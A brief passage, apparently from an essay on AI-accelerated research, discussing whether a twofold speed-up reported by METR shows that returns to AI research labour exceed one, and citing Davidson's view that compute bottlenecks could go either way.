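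Even on METR's account, a twofold speed-up doesn't show whether r is above 1. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes it as evidence against the strongest view of bottlenecks, that extra labour achieves little unless computing grows just as fast. But a shortage of computing could still slow progress later, and he thinks the matter "could go either way".
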